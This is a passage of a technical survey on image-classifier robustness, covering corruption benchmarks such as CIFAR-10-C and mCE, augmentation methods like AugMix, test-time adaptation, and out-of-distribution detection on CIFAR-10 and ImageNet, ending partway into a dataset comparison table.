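Some corruptions do much more harm than others, and a plain average of the errors depends mostly on the harmful ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divided a network's error on each corruption by that of a baseline network. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{base}}_{s,c}}$$

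The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of $\mathrm{CE}_c$ over all corruptions. Lower is better, and the baseline scores 100%. Here are two invented models on two corruptions, with errors averaged over the five severities:

| | Error on noise | Error on fog | Average error | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 20% | 35% | 100% |
| Model A | 25% (CE 50%) | 20% (CE 100%) | 22.5% | 75% |
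| Model B | 40% (CE 80%) | 10% (CE 50%) | 25% | 65% |

Model A makes fewer mistakes, but model B has the better mean corruption error (mCE), because halving a small error rate counts as much as halving a large one.

The same thing happens with real networks. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, compared an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with an ordinary one. The adversarially trained network was more accurate on corrupted pictures on average (81% against 77%), yet its mCE was 108%. Part of the reason is the brightness corruption, which barely affects an ordinary network. The ordinary network had an error of 5% on it and the adversarially trained network 13%, which gives a corruption error of about 255%.

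The score also depends on the choice of baseline. Hendrycks and Dietterich used AlexNet for ImageNet-C but noted that any baseline would do, and Yin's group used their own ordinary network. Many papers on CIFAR-10-C report a plain average without dividing by a baseline. *ODF-Net* (2026) calls this average mCE and warns in a footnote that its values aren't comparable with the normalised ones.

A network can have a low mCE simply because it is more accurate on all pictures, including clean ones. To measure how much the damage itself raises the error, Hendrycks and Dietterich defined a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing by AlexNet's figure. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7% on ImageNet-C but a relative mCE of 105%. It made fewer mistakes than AlexNet on damaged pictures, but its accuracy fell slightly more between clean pictures and damaged ones.

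### Why noise training helps with noise and hurts with fog

Adding random noise to the training pictures is a simple way to prepare a network for damaged pictures. Yin and colleagues compared this method with adversarial training and with AutoAugment, a mix of picture changes that its designers had tuned for accuracy on clean pictures. They removed AutoAugment's brightness and contrast changes because CIFAR-10-C includes both.

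| | Ordinary | Noise training | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 77.2% | 80.5% | 84.9% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| mCE | 100% | 98% | 108% | 64% |

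Their explanation uses the fact that any picture is a sum of wave patterns. A slow change from a dark corner to a light one is a low-frequency wave, and a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next is a high-frequency one. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies. Compared with them, noise has far more of its strength in the high frequencies, and blur mainly removes high frequencies. Fog and contrast changes mostly affect the low ones. For a picture $X$ and its corrupted version $C(X)$, the group measured the share of high-frequency change as

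$$\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2}$$

where $H$ keeps only the high frequencies.

A network trained on noisy pictures learns to ignore high frequencies, since noise makes them unreliable. It then depends more on low frequencies, which fog disturbs. Adversarial training has a similar effect. To check this, Yin's group added single waves of equal strength to test pictures. The ordinary network stayed accurate only when the waves had very low frequencies. The networks trained on noise or adversarial examples were much more accurate than the ordinary one at high frequencies but less accurate at the lowest. Filtering out high frequencies before pictures entered a network also improved its accuracy on noise and blur but reduced it on fog and contrast.

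Noise training clearly lowers accuracy under both fog and contrast changes. The evidence that adversarial training does the same is weaker. The adversarially trained network starts from a much lower clean accuracy and loses 10 points under contrast changes, compared with 14 for the ordinary network. Its low contrast score therefore doesn't show any special weakness. It does lose more on fog, 15 points compared with 6.

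Yin and colleagues trained a network on low-frequency random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency, and its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. If frequencies were the whole explanation, this training should have helped. They suggest that a network can safely ignore high frequencies but not low ones, which carry most of a photograph's content. Frequencies are therefore a fairly good guide to what noise training will do, but not to how to protect a network against fog.

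### AugMix and later methods

AutoAugment improved nearly every corruption, which suggested training on more varied changes. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, did this with simple operations such as rotating a picture, shifting it or reducing its number of shades:

1. Choose one to three operations at random and apply them in turn to the training picture.
2. Do this three times, each time from the original, and blend the three results with random weights.
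3. Blend the outcome with the original picture, again with a random weight.

Blending keeps the picture recognisable even when a single chain of operations would have ruined it. The network sees the original and two such mixtures, and training minimises

$$L(p_{\text{orig}}, y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{orig}};\,p_1;\,p_2)$$

Here $p_{\text{orig}}$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the network's class probabilities for the three pictures. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JS, is zero when these probabilities agree and grows as they differ, so minimizing it trains the network to give all three pictures the same answer.

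To follow the rule against training on the test corruptions, AugMix excludes noise, blur and operations that change contrast, colour, brightness or sharpness. It raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 71.0% to 87.5% across four types of network, compared with 72.8% for adversarial training. On CIFAR-100-C, it raised accuracy from 44.4% to 61.7%.

Later gains were smaller. In *A Winning Hand* (2021), a network trained with AugMix reached 89.2%, and a version with 90% of its weights removed reached 90.1%. RobustBench, kept by Croce and colleagues, also has a ranking for corruptions. NoisyMix, which adds noise and blends of different pictures to AugMix, scores 92.78% there. In *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025), Siedel, Regmi and colleagues reached 93.54%. They trained on real and synthetic pictures, repainted some of them in the style of paintings,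 made simple random changes, erased patches and added noise.

Synthetic pictures alone raised accuracy only from 71.6% to 72.8% in their tests. In adversarial training, by contrast, synthetic pictures produced much of the progress after 2021. A likely reason is that ordinary training on clean synthetic pictures doesn't expose the model to damaged ones, while adversarial training attacks every added picture.

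### Do the training changes resemble the test?

The best network from Siedel's group scores 97.0% on clean images and 93.5% on corrupted ones. With a gap that small, common corruptions would be nearly solved if the 15 in the test represented all the others.

Yin's group trained networks on all but one of the corruptions they could apply in training, then tested them on the one left out. Accuracy on shot noise rose from 67.7% to 93.4%, but accuracy on fog rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%. The training corruptions included close relatives of shot noise, such as speckle noise, but none of fog.

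Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that the same can happen when researchers obey the rule. Blending several shifted copies of a picture, as AugMix does, produces something very like motion blur, although no blur is on the list of operations. They set out to measure such resemblance. For a change $t$, such as a rotation or added noise, they recorded how it moves the last hidden layer $\hat f$ of an ordinary network, averaged over pictures:

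$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big]$$

Two changes are similar if these averages are close. The distance from a training method to a corruption is then that of the closest change found in a large random sample $A$ of the changes the method makes:

$$d_{\text{MSD}} = \min_{a \in A}\ \big\|f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\|$$

They call this the minimal sample distance. It uses the closest change instead of the average one because networks learn from rare examples. Networks trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise made few errors on impulse noise unless almost none of the training pictures contained it.

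To test the measure, Mintun and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with each of the 512 possible combinations of nine basic operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so combinations closer to a corruption usually did better on it. Brightness was an exception.

They then built a second test, CIFAR-10-$\bar{C}$ (read "C-bar"). It uses the ten of 30 new corruptions that were least like those in CIFAR-10-C, with severities set so that both tests were equally hard for an ordinary network. They fixed this procedure before seeing how any of the training methods performed.

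| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-$\bar{C}$ | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.0% | 72.9% | – |
| AutoAugment | 80.6% | 79.0% | about 80% |
| AugMix | 88.9% | 84.0% | about 70% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 83.0% | 76.2% | about a third |

AugMix is still the best of the four, so a large part of its benefit is real. Patch Gaussian beats AutoAugment on the old test but loses to it on the new one. Mintun's group also tested five ImageNet models whose robustness comes mainly from something other than image augmentation, and found no consistent drop on the corresponding ImageNet test. The new corruptions are therefore unlikely to be simply harder.

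CIFAR-10-C can also understate how much a method helps. In tests by Siedel and colleagues, erasing random patches of the training pictures raised accuracy by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10-C and by 7.9 on CIFAR-10-$\bar{C}$. One of the corruptions in CIFAR-10-$\bar{C}$ covers parts of the picture with a checkerboard, and CIFAR-10-C has nothing similar.

Mintun and colleagues compare the situation to ordinary machine learning with a tiny dataset, with picture changes as the training examples and the 15 corruptions as the test examples. They recommend choosing settings on one set of corruptions and running the final test on a separate, dissimilar set. The four extra corruptions from 2019 are too similar to the other 15 to serve this purpose. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) argues that two corruptions overlap if robustness to one goes along with robustness to the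 other, and that the choice of corruptions can therefore strongly affect the robustness estimate. Seven of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C are kinds of noise or blur.

### Artificial damage and natural change

Results on even a broad set of artificial corruptions may not predict how a network handles pictures that differ naturally. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) examined this by testing 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Its natural shifts used only unmodified pictures, such as the replicated test set ImageNetV2, household objects in unusual settings and neighbouring frames of videos.

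To remove the effect of clean accuracy, they fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts an ordinary model's accuracy on the new set from its accuracy on the usual one, and defined effective robustness as the amount by which a model exceeds the prediction:

$$\rho = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}} - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{usual}})$$

If ordinary models that score 80% on the usual test set score 68% on the new one, a model that scores 80% on the usual set and 71% on the new one has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

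Many models had high effective robustness to artificial corruptions but almost none on ImageNetV2. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. Training on much more varied data helped most, by about 1 to 2 points on the replicated and similar sets, but it didn't always help, and one model trained on 300 million pictures had an effective robustness of −0.23.

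Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disagreed, using four new datasets. Two of them supported the artificial tests:

- ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects. AugMix combined with DeepAugment, which distorts pictures by disturbing the inside of an image-processing network, cut the error from 63.9% to 53.2%. Error on ordinary photographs of the same classes hardly changed.
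- Real Blurry Images has 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped here.

The other two did not. A network trained on North American shop fronts from Google's street photographs had an error of 27.2% on similar shops and 56.7% on French ones. AugMix lowered the French figure only to 55.4%, and the other methods tested raised it. In a set of clothing pictures with altered viewpoint, zoom and size, no method helped beyond its effect on ordinary accuracy.

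The two groups disagree more about what to conclude from the results than about the results themselves. Taori and colleagues also tested ImageNet-R and found an effective robustness of 11.2 points for AugMix with DeepAugment. ImageNetV2, by contrast, is poorly suited to showing benefits from noise and blur training, because its pictures are neither noisy nor blurred and nearly all models lie close to the fitted curve anyway. Mintun's group proposed that gains carry over when the natural change looks like the artificial one, which fits the results on both blurry photographs and French shops.

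Hendrycks and colleagues go too far in calling ImageNet-C a proxy for real-world robustness in general. Their only direct evidence on natural corruptions is for blur, and they had no comparable photographs of snow, fog or sensor noise. Both studies also used ImageNet, so their findings apply to CIFAR-10-C only by analogy.

### Adapting to damage during use

All the methods so far prepare a network before it is given corrupted images. Test-time adaptation instead adjusts a trained network during use, based on the incoming images but not their labels. CIFAR-10-C has become a standard test for this approach. Test-time adaptation relaxes the benchmark's original rule because the network learns from the test corruptions themselves, so its scores shouldn't be ranked with those of fixed networks.

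*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) compares three methods on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity. The simplest, BN-adapt, changes only batch normalisation, a step in which the network subtracts each feature's average and divides by its spread. Networks normally use the averages and spreads from training, but BN-adapt uses those of the test batch. If a feature averages 5 on clear pictures and 2 on foggy ones, subtracting 5 puts the foggy values around −3 instead of the usual zero, while subtracting the foggy batch's own average puts them back around zero. TENT does this too, and adjusts the scale and shift of each feature to make the network's answers more confident. It minimises their average entropy, $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, which is zero when one class has all the probability. EATA works like TENT but learns only from pictures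 on which the network is already fairly confident.

| Severity | No adaptation | BN-adapt | TENT | EATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.90% | 90.37% | 90.87% | 90.41% |
| 3 | 74.92% | 86.50% | 87.55% | 86.55% |
| 5 | 56.49% | 79.56% | 81.42% | 79.69% |

At severity 5, BN-adapt yields a 23-point improvement without any training, compared with 25 points for TENT. Much of the harm from these corruptions therefore comes from outdated batch-normalization averages, at least in this network.

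Adaptation lowered accuracy in six or seven of the 75 conditions, depending on the method. These were mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast and focus, on which the network was already at least 90% accurate. The largest reported loss was only 1.14 points, for TENT at the mildest brightness change. Other papers would usually miss these losses because they test only at severity 5. *SPeaR* (2026) tests only at that level on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, and describes this as common practice. In ordinary camera use, mild changes are probably far more common than severe ones.

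The usual test also makes adaptation easier because each batch contains a single corruption and an even mix of classes, so the batch averages are a good guide to the corruption's effect. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) calls this the mild scenario and adds "wild" ones with uneven classes, mixed corruptions, or one picture at a time, which leaves no batch to average over.

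Over long use, a network that learns from its own mistakes could get steadily worse. Guha Majumdar and Saha found no such decline over 256 batches, but that is a short run. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes the standard CIFAR test as relatively simple and unrepresentative of real use. The paper sorts the corruptions into easy, medium and hard groups and repeats them in cycles. Results on ten classes may also not hold for more classes. According to the survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), methods that only update the averages do noticeably worse on CIFAR-100-C than on CIFAR-10-C. On ImageNet-C at severity 5, the best method in the survey still gets 54.8% of the pictures wrong, compared with 82.0% without adaptation.

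## CIFAR-10 against other picture sets: detecting unfamiliar inputs

The tests described so far use only pictures that belong to one of the classifier's classes, but in practice a classifier also receives pictures that belong to none of them. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 has to label a picture of a house number or a bedroom as one of ten kinds of animal or vehicle, and it sometimes does so with high confidence. Researchers call such a picture an out-of-distribution input. To test whether a model can detect these inputs, they mix CIFAR-10's test pictures with pictures from another set.

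A detector gives each picture a strangeness score and flags pictures that score above a chosen limit. Lowering the limit catches more unfamiliar pictures but also flags more familiar ones. To avoid choosing a limit, researchers plot the share of unfamiliar pictures caught against the share of familiar pictures wrongly flagged, for every possible limit, and report the area under this curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar picture scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Suppose three CIFAR-10 pictures score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar pictures score 0.4 and 0.9. The unfamiliar picture scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing gives 50%, and a figure below 50% means that the detector mostly gives familiar pictures the higher score.

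Another common measure is the false-positive rate. Researchers set the detector's threshold so that it correctly identifies 95% of one kind of picture, familiar or unfamiliar, then measure how often it is wrong about the other kind. Papers differ on which kind they use to set the threshold, so their figures aren't always comparable.

Krizhevsky had already suggested in 2009 that CIFAR-100 could supply negative examples for CIFAR-10, such as pickup trucks, which CIFAR-10 leaves out. Pickups also show why this pairing is hard, since the test counts it as a mistake when a detector accepts a pickup as a truck, even though most people would call it one.

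### Confidence as a warning sign

The simplest detector flags a picture when the classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to its top class, is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested this method in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. With a CIFAR-10 network, they got an AUROC of 95% against photographs of scenes and 97% against random noise. With an MNIST network, they got 85% against printed letters.

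The probabilities were misleading, since the MNIST network gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. The AUROC was still 90% because real digits usually got even higher confidence. Confidence can therefore rank pictures fairly well even when it is inaccurate as a probability.

According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), this paper gave the task its name. It also reused existing datasets as the unfamiliar inputs, since earlier work had often relied on poor or proprietary ones. That made the test easy to repeat, but nobody had designed those datasets to be compared with CIFAR-10.

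*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) soon improved detection with ODIN, a method that alters each picture slightly before measuring confidence. The paper reported that the false-positive rate fell from 34.7% to 4.3%. But ODIN was tuned separately for each source of unfamiliar pictures, and a user who doesn't know which sources to expect can't do that.

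### House numbers with a higher likelihood than the training pictures

Generative models can fail to detect unfamiliar pictures, although they seem better suited to the task. They learn a probability density over whole pictures, so a picture unlike the training set should get a low density, or likelihood. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports the opposite for Glow, a model that computes the likelihood exactly. After training on CIFAR-10, Glow needed 3.46 bits per pixel value for CIFAR-10's test pictures and only 2.39 for SVHN's house numbers, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Over the 3,072 values in a picture, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number had a likelihood about $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 picture.

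Two other kinds of generative model showed the same effect, and averaging five Glow models didn't help. The effect also appeared between Fashion-MNIST and MNIST. It did not appear when SVHN was the training set and CIFAR-10 the unfamiliar one, since that model gave CIFAR-10 the lower likelihood.

Nalisnick's group explained the result by the spread of the pixel values. For example, a bell curve fitted to numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 has a log density at $x$ of a constant minus $x^2/200$. On average, this is 0.5 below the peak for the training numbers, but only 0.125 below it for other numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The second group has the higher likelihood because it lies closer to the centre.

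For pictures, they approximated the log density around the average picture. If both sets have the same average, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{SVHN}}[\log p]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{CIFAR-10}}[\log p]\;\approx\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big\{H\,(\Sigma_{\text{SVHN}}-\Sigma_{\text{CIFAR-10}})\big\}$$

where $H$ describes how the log density curves and each $\Sigma$ how the pixel values in a set vary. SVHN's values vary less in all three colours. For a simplified version of Glow, the log density curves downwards, so two negative factors give a positive result whatever the model's weights are. The group also made pictures greyer, which reduces the spread, and their likelihood rose as predicted.

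The group acknowledged that the approximation is crude. It also requires the two sets to have equal averages, but at some positions in the picture their averages differ by nearly 38 brightness steps out of 255.

A year later, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, argued that familiar pictures should have a typical likelihood rather than a high one. For a set of 3,072 independent draws from the same normal distribution, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly every such set lies about $\sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 55$ standard deviations away from it. A likelihood far above the typical range is therefore as suspicious as one far below it. Their test based on this idea judges batches of pictures of one kind and is less useful for a single picture.

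### The explanation from picture complexity

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, compared likelihoods across a dozen picture sets. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gave the highest likelihood to plain single-colour pictures, followed by handwritten characters and digits, and the lowest to random noise. The researchers measured a picture's complexity by its file size after lossless compression, and found a correlation below −0.9 between file size and likelihood.

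They also averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks, and its likelihood rose steadily. They took this as evidence for the complexity explanation, but averaging also shrinks the spread of the values, and blocks of two by two pixels already halve it. The greying experiment has the reverse problem, because greyer pictures are also easier to compress. The handwritten digits are better evidence for complexity. Their large black areas are far from CIFAR-10's average picture, so the argument from spread doesn't apply to them, yet their likelihood was even higher than SVHN's.

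The group's remedy subtracts the complexity:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

Both terms are in bits per pixel value, and $L$ is the compressed size. Suppose the model uses 2.4 bits for a house number and the compressor uses 2.6, while for a CIFAR-10 photograph the model uses 3.5 and the compressor 4.5. The house number scores −0.2 and the photograph −1.0, so the house number is now rated as less familiar. The model has an advantage over the general-purpose compressor mainly on the kind of picture it was trained on.

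With Glow, this raised the AUROC against SVHN from 8.3% to 95.0%, and against MNIST from 0.1% to 100%. Against CIFAR-100, the AUROC rose only from 58.2% to 73.6% with Glow, and from 52.6% to 53.5% with another model, PixelCNN++. Even the 73.6% overstates how well the score detects unfamiliar classes, because the group compared unfamiliar pictures with CIFAR-10's training pictures. CIFAR-10's own test pictures got 61.8% in the same comparison, so the score partly detects that a picture was not in the training set, whatever its class.

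*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) attributed the problem to image backgrounds instead, and compared the model's likelihoods with those of a second model trained on altered pictures. This raised the AUROC for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST from 9.1% to 99.6%. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that complexity strongly affects newer diffusion models too.

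### Outlier exposure

All these methods learn only from familiar pictures. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, also showed the classifier sample strangers, taken from Tiny Images. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k}\log f_c(x')\Big]$$

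where $f_c$ is the probability the network gives to class $c$, $k$ is the number of classes, and $\lambda$ was 0.5. The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability, so a CIFAR-10 network learns to answer a stranger with 10% for each class. The detector then flags low confidence, as before.

The group tested the detector on types of unfamiliar input that had not been used for training or tuning. False alarms are the familiar pictures that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar inputs.

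| Familiar set | Strangers | AUROC before | AUROC after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 91.8% | 98.4% | 28.8% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 88.4% | 97.7% | 42.8% | 12.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 (scenes) | 87.8% | 96.2% | 47.5% | 17.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.9% | 93.3% | 43.5% | 28.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | average of eight sets | 89.3% | 97.8% | 34.9% | 9.5% |
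| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4% | 75.7% | 64.9% | 62.1% |

These are large gains, but a detector with an AUROC of 97.8% can still perform poorly in practice. If one picture in a thousand is unfamiliar, a detector with a 9.5% false alarm rate raises about a hundred false alarms for every correct one.

There is almost no gain in the last row. One likely reason is that a CIFAR-100 network has a closely matching class for many CIFAR-10 pictures, such as "wolf" for a dog or "pickup truck" for a truck, and training on random web pictures doesn't teach it to reject these.

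The variety of the outlier pictures used in training mattered more than their number. Using 50,000 pictures from Tiny Images worked nearly as well as using many more. Noisy copies of the training pictures did not help, because the network memorised what the noise looked like. Pictures from an image generator raised the AUROC from 88.1% to only 89.6%, while Tiny Images raised it to 97.2%. Outlier exposure also raised the AUROC of PixelCNN++ against SVHN from 15.8% to 75.8%, but catching 95% of the house numbers still meant wrongly flagging 87% of the CIFAR-10 pictures.

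After Tiny Images was withdrawn, researchers needed another source of unfamiliar pictures. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich offer a subset of 300,000 Tiny Images pictures on *outlier exposure*, the web page for their code. They removed pictures from the classes in CIFAR and in two scene collections used for testing, as well as pictures with "divisive metadata". *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) uses this subset and gives the withdrawal as the reason. The filtering removes much of what people objected to in the labels, but the pictures still come from Tiny Images, which its creators asked everyone to delete.

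*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) used OpenImages, a separate collection of photographs, instead of Tiny Images for outlier exposure. This lowered a CIFAR-10 network's average false-positive rate from 53.0% to 15.2%. Against CIFAR-100, the rate fell only from 60.4% to 54.1%, a much smaller improvement than with Tiny Images. The two experiments differ in other ways, but a plausible cause is that CIFAR-100 came from Tiny Images, so the original method trained on pictures very similar to the unfamiliar images used to test it.

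### Why the pairings can mislead

SVHN is often used as the unfamiliar set for CIFAR-10 models, but a detector can do well on it without recognising any objects. House numbers are smoother and less varied than photographs, so file size alone separates many of them from CIFAR-10 pictures. A detector that relies on such statistics may fail when they change. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) varied SVHN's brightness and tested a likelihood-ratio detector whose second model was trained on blurred pictures. The AUROC was 99.5% at a fifth of normal brightness, 94.7% at normal brightness and 31.2% at 1.8 times normal, although house numbers are equally unfamiliar to a CIFAR-10 model in all three cases.

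Resizing can also reveal which set a picture came from. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) describes a widely used group of test sets, for which researchers cut 32-by-32 patches out of larger pictures or shrank whole pictures to that size. A program that shrinks a picture by skipping pixels leaves jagged edges, while one that averages them leaves soft ones. If CIFAR-10's pictures were shrunk by a different program, a detector can use these edges to distinguish the sets.

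The results in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* suggest that this can happen in training too. One network, trained to separate CIFAR-10 from OpenImages, had a false-positive rate of 0.04% on new OpenImages pictures and 0% on resized pictures of classrooms, but 54% on random pictures from Tiny Images. Both OpenImages and Tiny Images contain a great variety of web pictures, so subject matter can hardly explain the gap. The network had more probably learned how each collection's pictures were processed. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection by Self-Distillation and Negative Sampling* (2022) tries to prevent such shortcuts by shrinking its sample of unfamiliar pictures to CIFAR's size before changing them in any other way, but this doesn't remove traces of the shrinking itself.

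Some pictures meant to be unfamiliar also show familiar things. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a standard set of detection tests, left out 1,203 Tiny ImageNet pictures and 1,305 Places365 pictures whose content overlapped with CIFAR's classes. Without this step, about 12% of Tiny ImageNet's 10,000 test pictures would be wrongly labelled as unfamiliar. A detector that judged every picture correctly by its class would separate those 12% from CIFAR pictures no better than chance, so its AUROC could not exceed about 94%, while a detector that reacted only to traces of resizing could score 100%.

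Zhang's group dropped two resized sets because they had obvious artefacts. They also divided the unfamiliar images for CIFAR-10 into a near group, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and a far group of digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. CIFAR-100 is especially useful because it comes from the same source as CIFAR-10, so the two sets differ mainly in the objects they show. The group also used separate classes of unfamiliar images for training, tuning and testing. In the first version of OpenOOD, some of these classes had appeared in both training and testing, which turned detection into ordinary classification.

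Under these rules, ODIN no longer beat the plain confidence baseline. With its settings chosen on separate pictures, it scored 82.9% on the near group and 88.0% on the far group, while the baseline scored 88.0% and 90.7%.

### How the rankings change on ImageNet

OpenOOD applies the same methods to CIFAR-10, to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and to 200 of those classes. Each cell in the table below gives the AUROC for near, then far, unfamiliar pictures. The nearest-neighbour method (KNN) measures how far a picture's features are from those of the training pictures. ReAct caps unusually large features, ASH removes most features and rescales the rest, and GradNorm uses the size of a gradient.

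| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 200 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence baseline | 88.0 / 90.7 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| KNN | 90.6 / 93.0 | 81.6 / 93.2 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
| ReAct | 87.1 / 90.4 | 81.9 / 92.3 | 77.4 / 93.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 / 78.5 | 82.4 / 93.9 | 78.2 / 95.7 |
| GradNorm | 54.9 / 57.6 | 72.8 / 84.3 | 73.0 / 90.3 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8 / 96.0 | 84.8 / 89.0 | not tested |

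Zhang and colleagues used both CIFAR-10 and the full ImageNet to test 19 detection methods that need no special training. On unfamiliar images that resemble the training data, KNN ranked first on CIFAR-10 and fifteenth on ImageNet, while ASH rose from sixteenth to first. Across all 19 methods, the rank correlation between the two datasets is only about 0.28. A researcher who tested only on CIFAR-10 would have discarded ASH and found GradNorm hardly better than guessing.

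The number of classes seems to matter more than picture size or network type, though the unfamiliar pictures also changed between CIFAR and ImageNet. Larger pictures are probably not the main reason, because CIFAR-100's pictures are the same size as CIFAR-10's, and ASH already beat the baseline there, by 80.6% to 77.8%, on the unfamiliar pictures least like CIFAR-100's own. Network type isn't the main reason either, because Zhang's group used the same type for both CIFAR sets and for the 200 ImageNet classes. The group attributed part of the inconsistency to differences in how designers had tested their methods.

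Outlier exposure lost most of its advantage when the test moved from CIFAR-10 to 200 ImageNet classes. The method trains on sample unfamiliar images, which for CIFAR-10 came from ImageNet classes that appear in none of the tests. There it beat the baseline by 6.8 points on unfamiliar images close to the known classes. Some of that gain may again come from shared image processing, because Tiny ImageNet supplies part of this near group. With the 200 ImageNet classes, it beat the baseline by only 1.5 points on near images and fell 1.1 points below it on far ones. *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials* reports that the method's designers could not get it to work on the full ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels, although it had worked on Tiny ImageNet at 64 by 64.

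Changing how the classifier is trained can matter as much as changing the detector. When Zhang's group trained the ImageNet classifier with AugMix, which blends altered copies of each picture, ASH's score on unfamiliar pictures that resemble ImageNet's rose from 78.2% to 82.2%. They also ran a stricter test that counted damaged, restyled and newly collected pictures of ImageNet's classes as familiar, since a blurry picture of a dog still shows a dog. Every method they tried performed poorly on this test.

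## From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet: which robustness findings held

Accuracy dropped on newly collected test sets for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but the ranking of detectors changed almost completely between the two. Findings about attacks and defences tend to hold on ImageNet, but the size of the effect changes, and settings tuned on one dataset may be useless on the other.

### What changes between the two tests

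Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran attacks on both sets under the usual conditions, which differ in nearly every respect:

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per picture | 32×32×3 = 3,072 | 224×224×3 = 150,528 |
| Classes | 10 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy from guessing | 10% | 0.1% |
| Training pictures | 50,000 | 1,281,167 |
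| Test pictures in the usual attack test | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Usual budget per pixel value | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Greatest Euclidean length within that budget | 1.7 | 6.1 |

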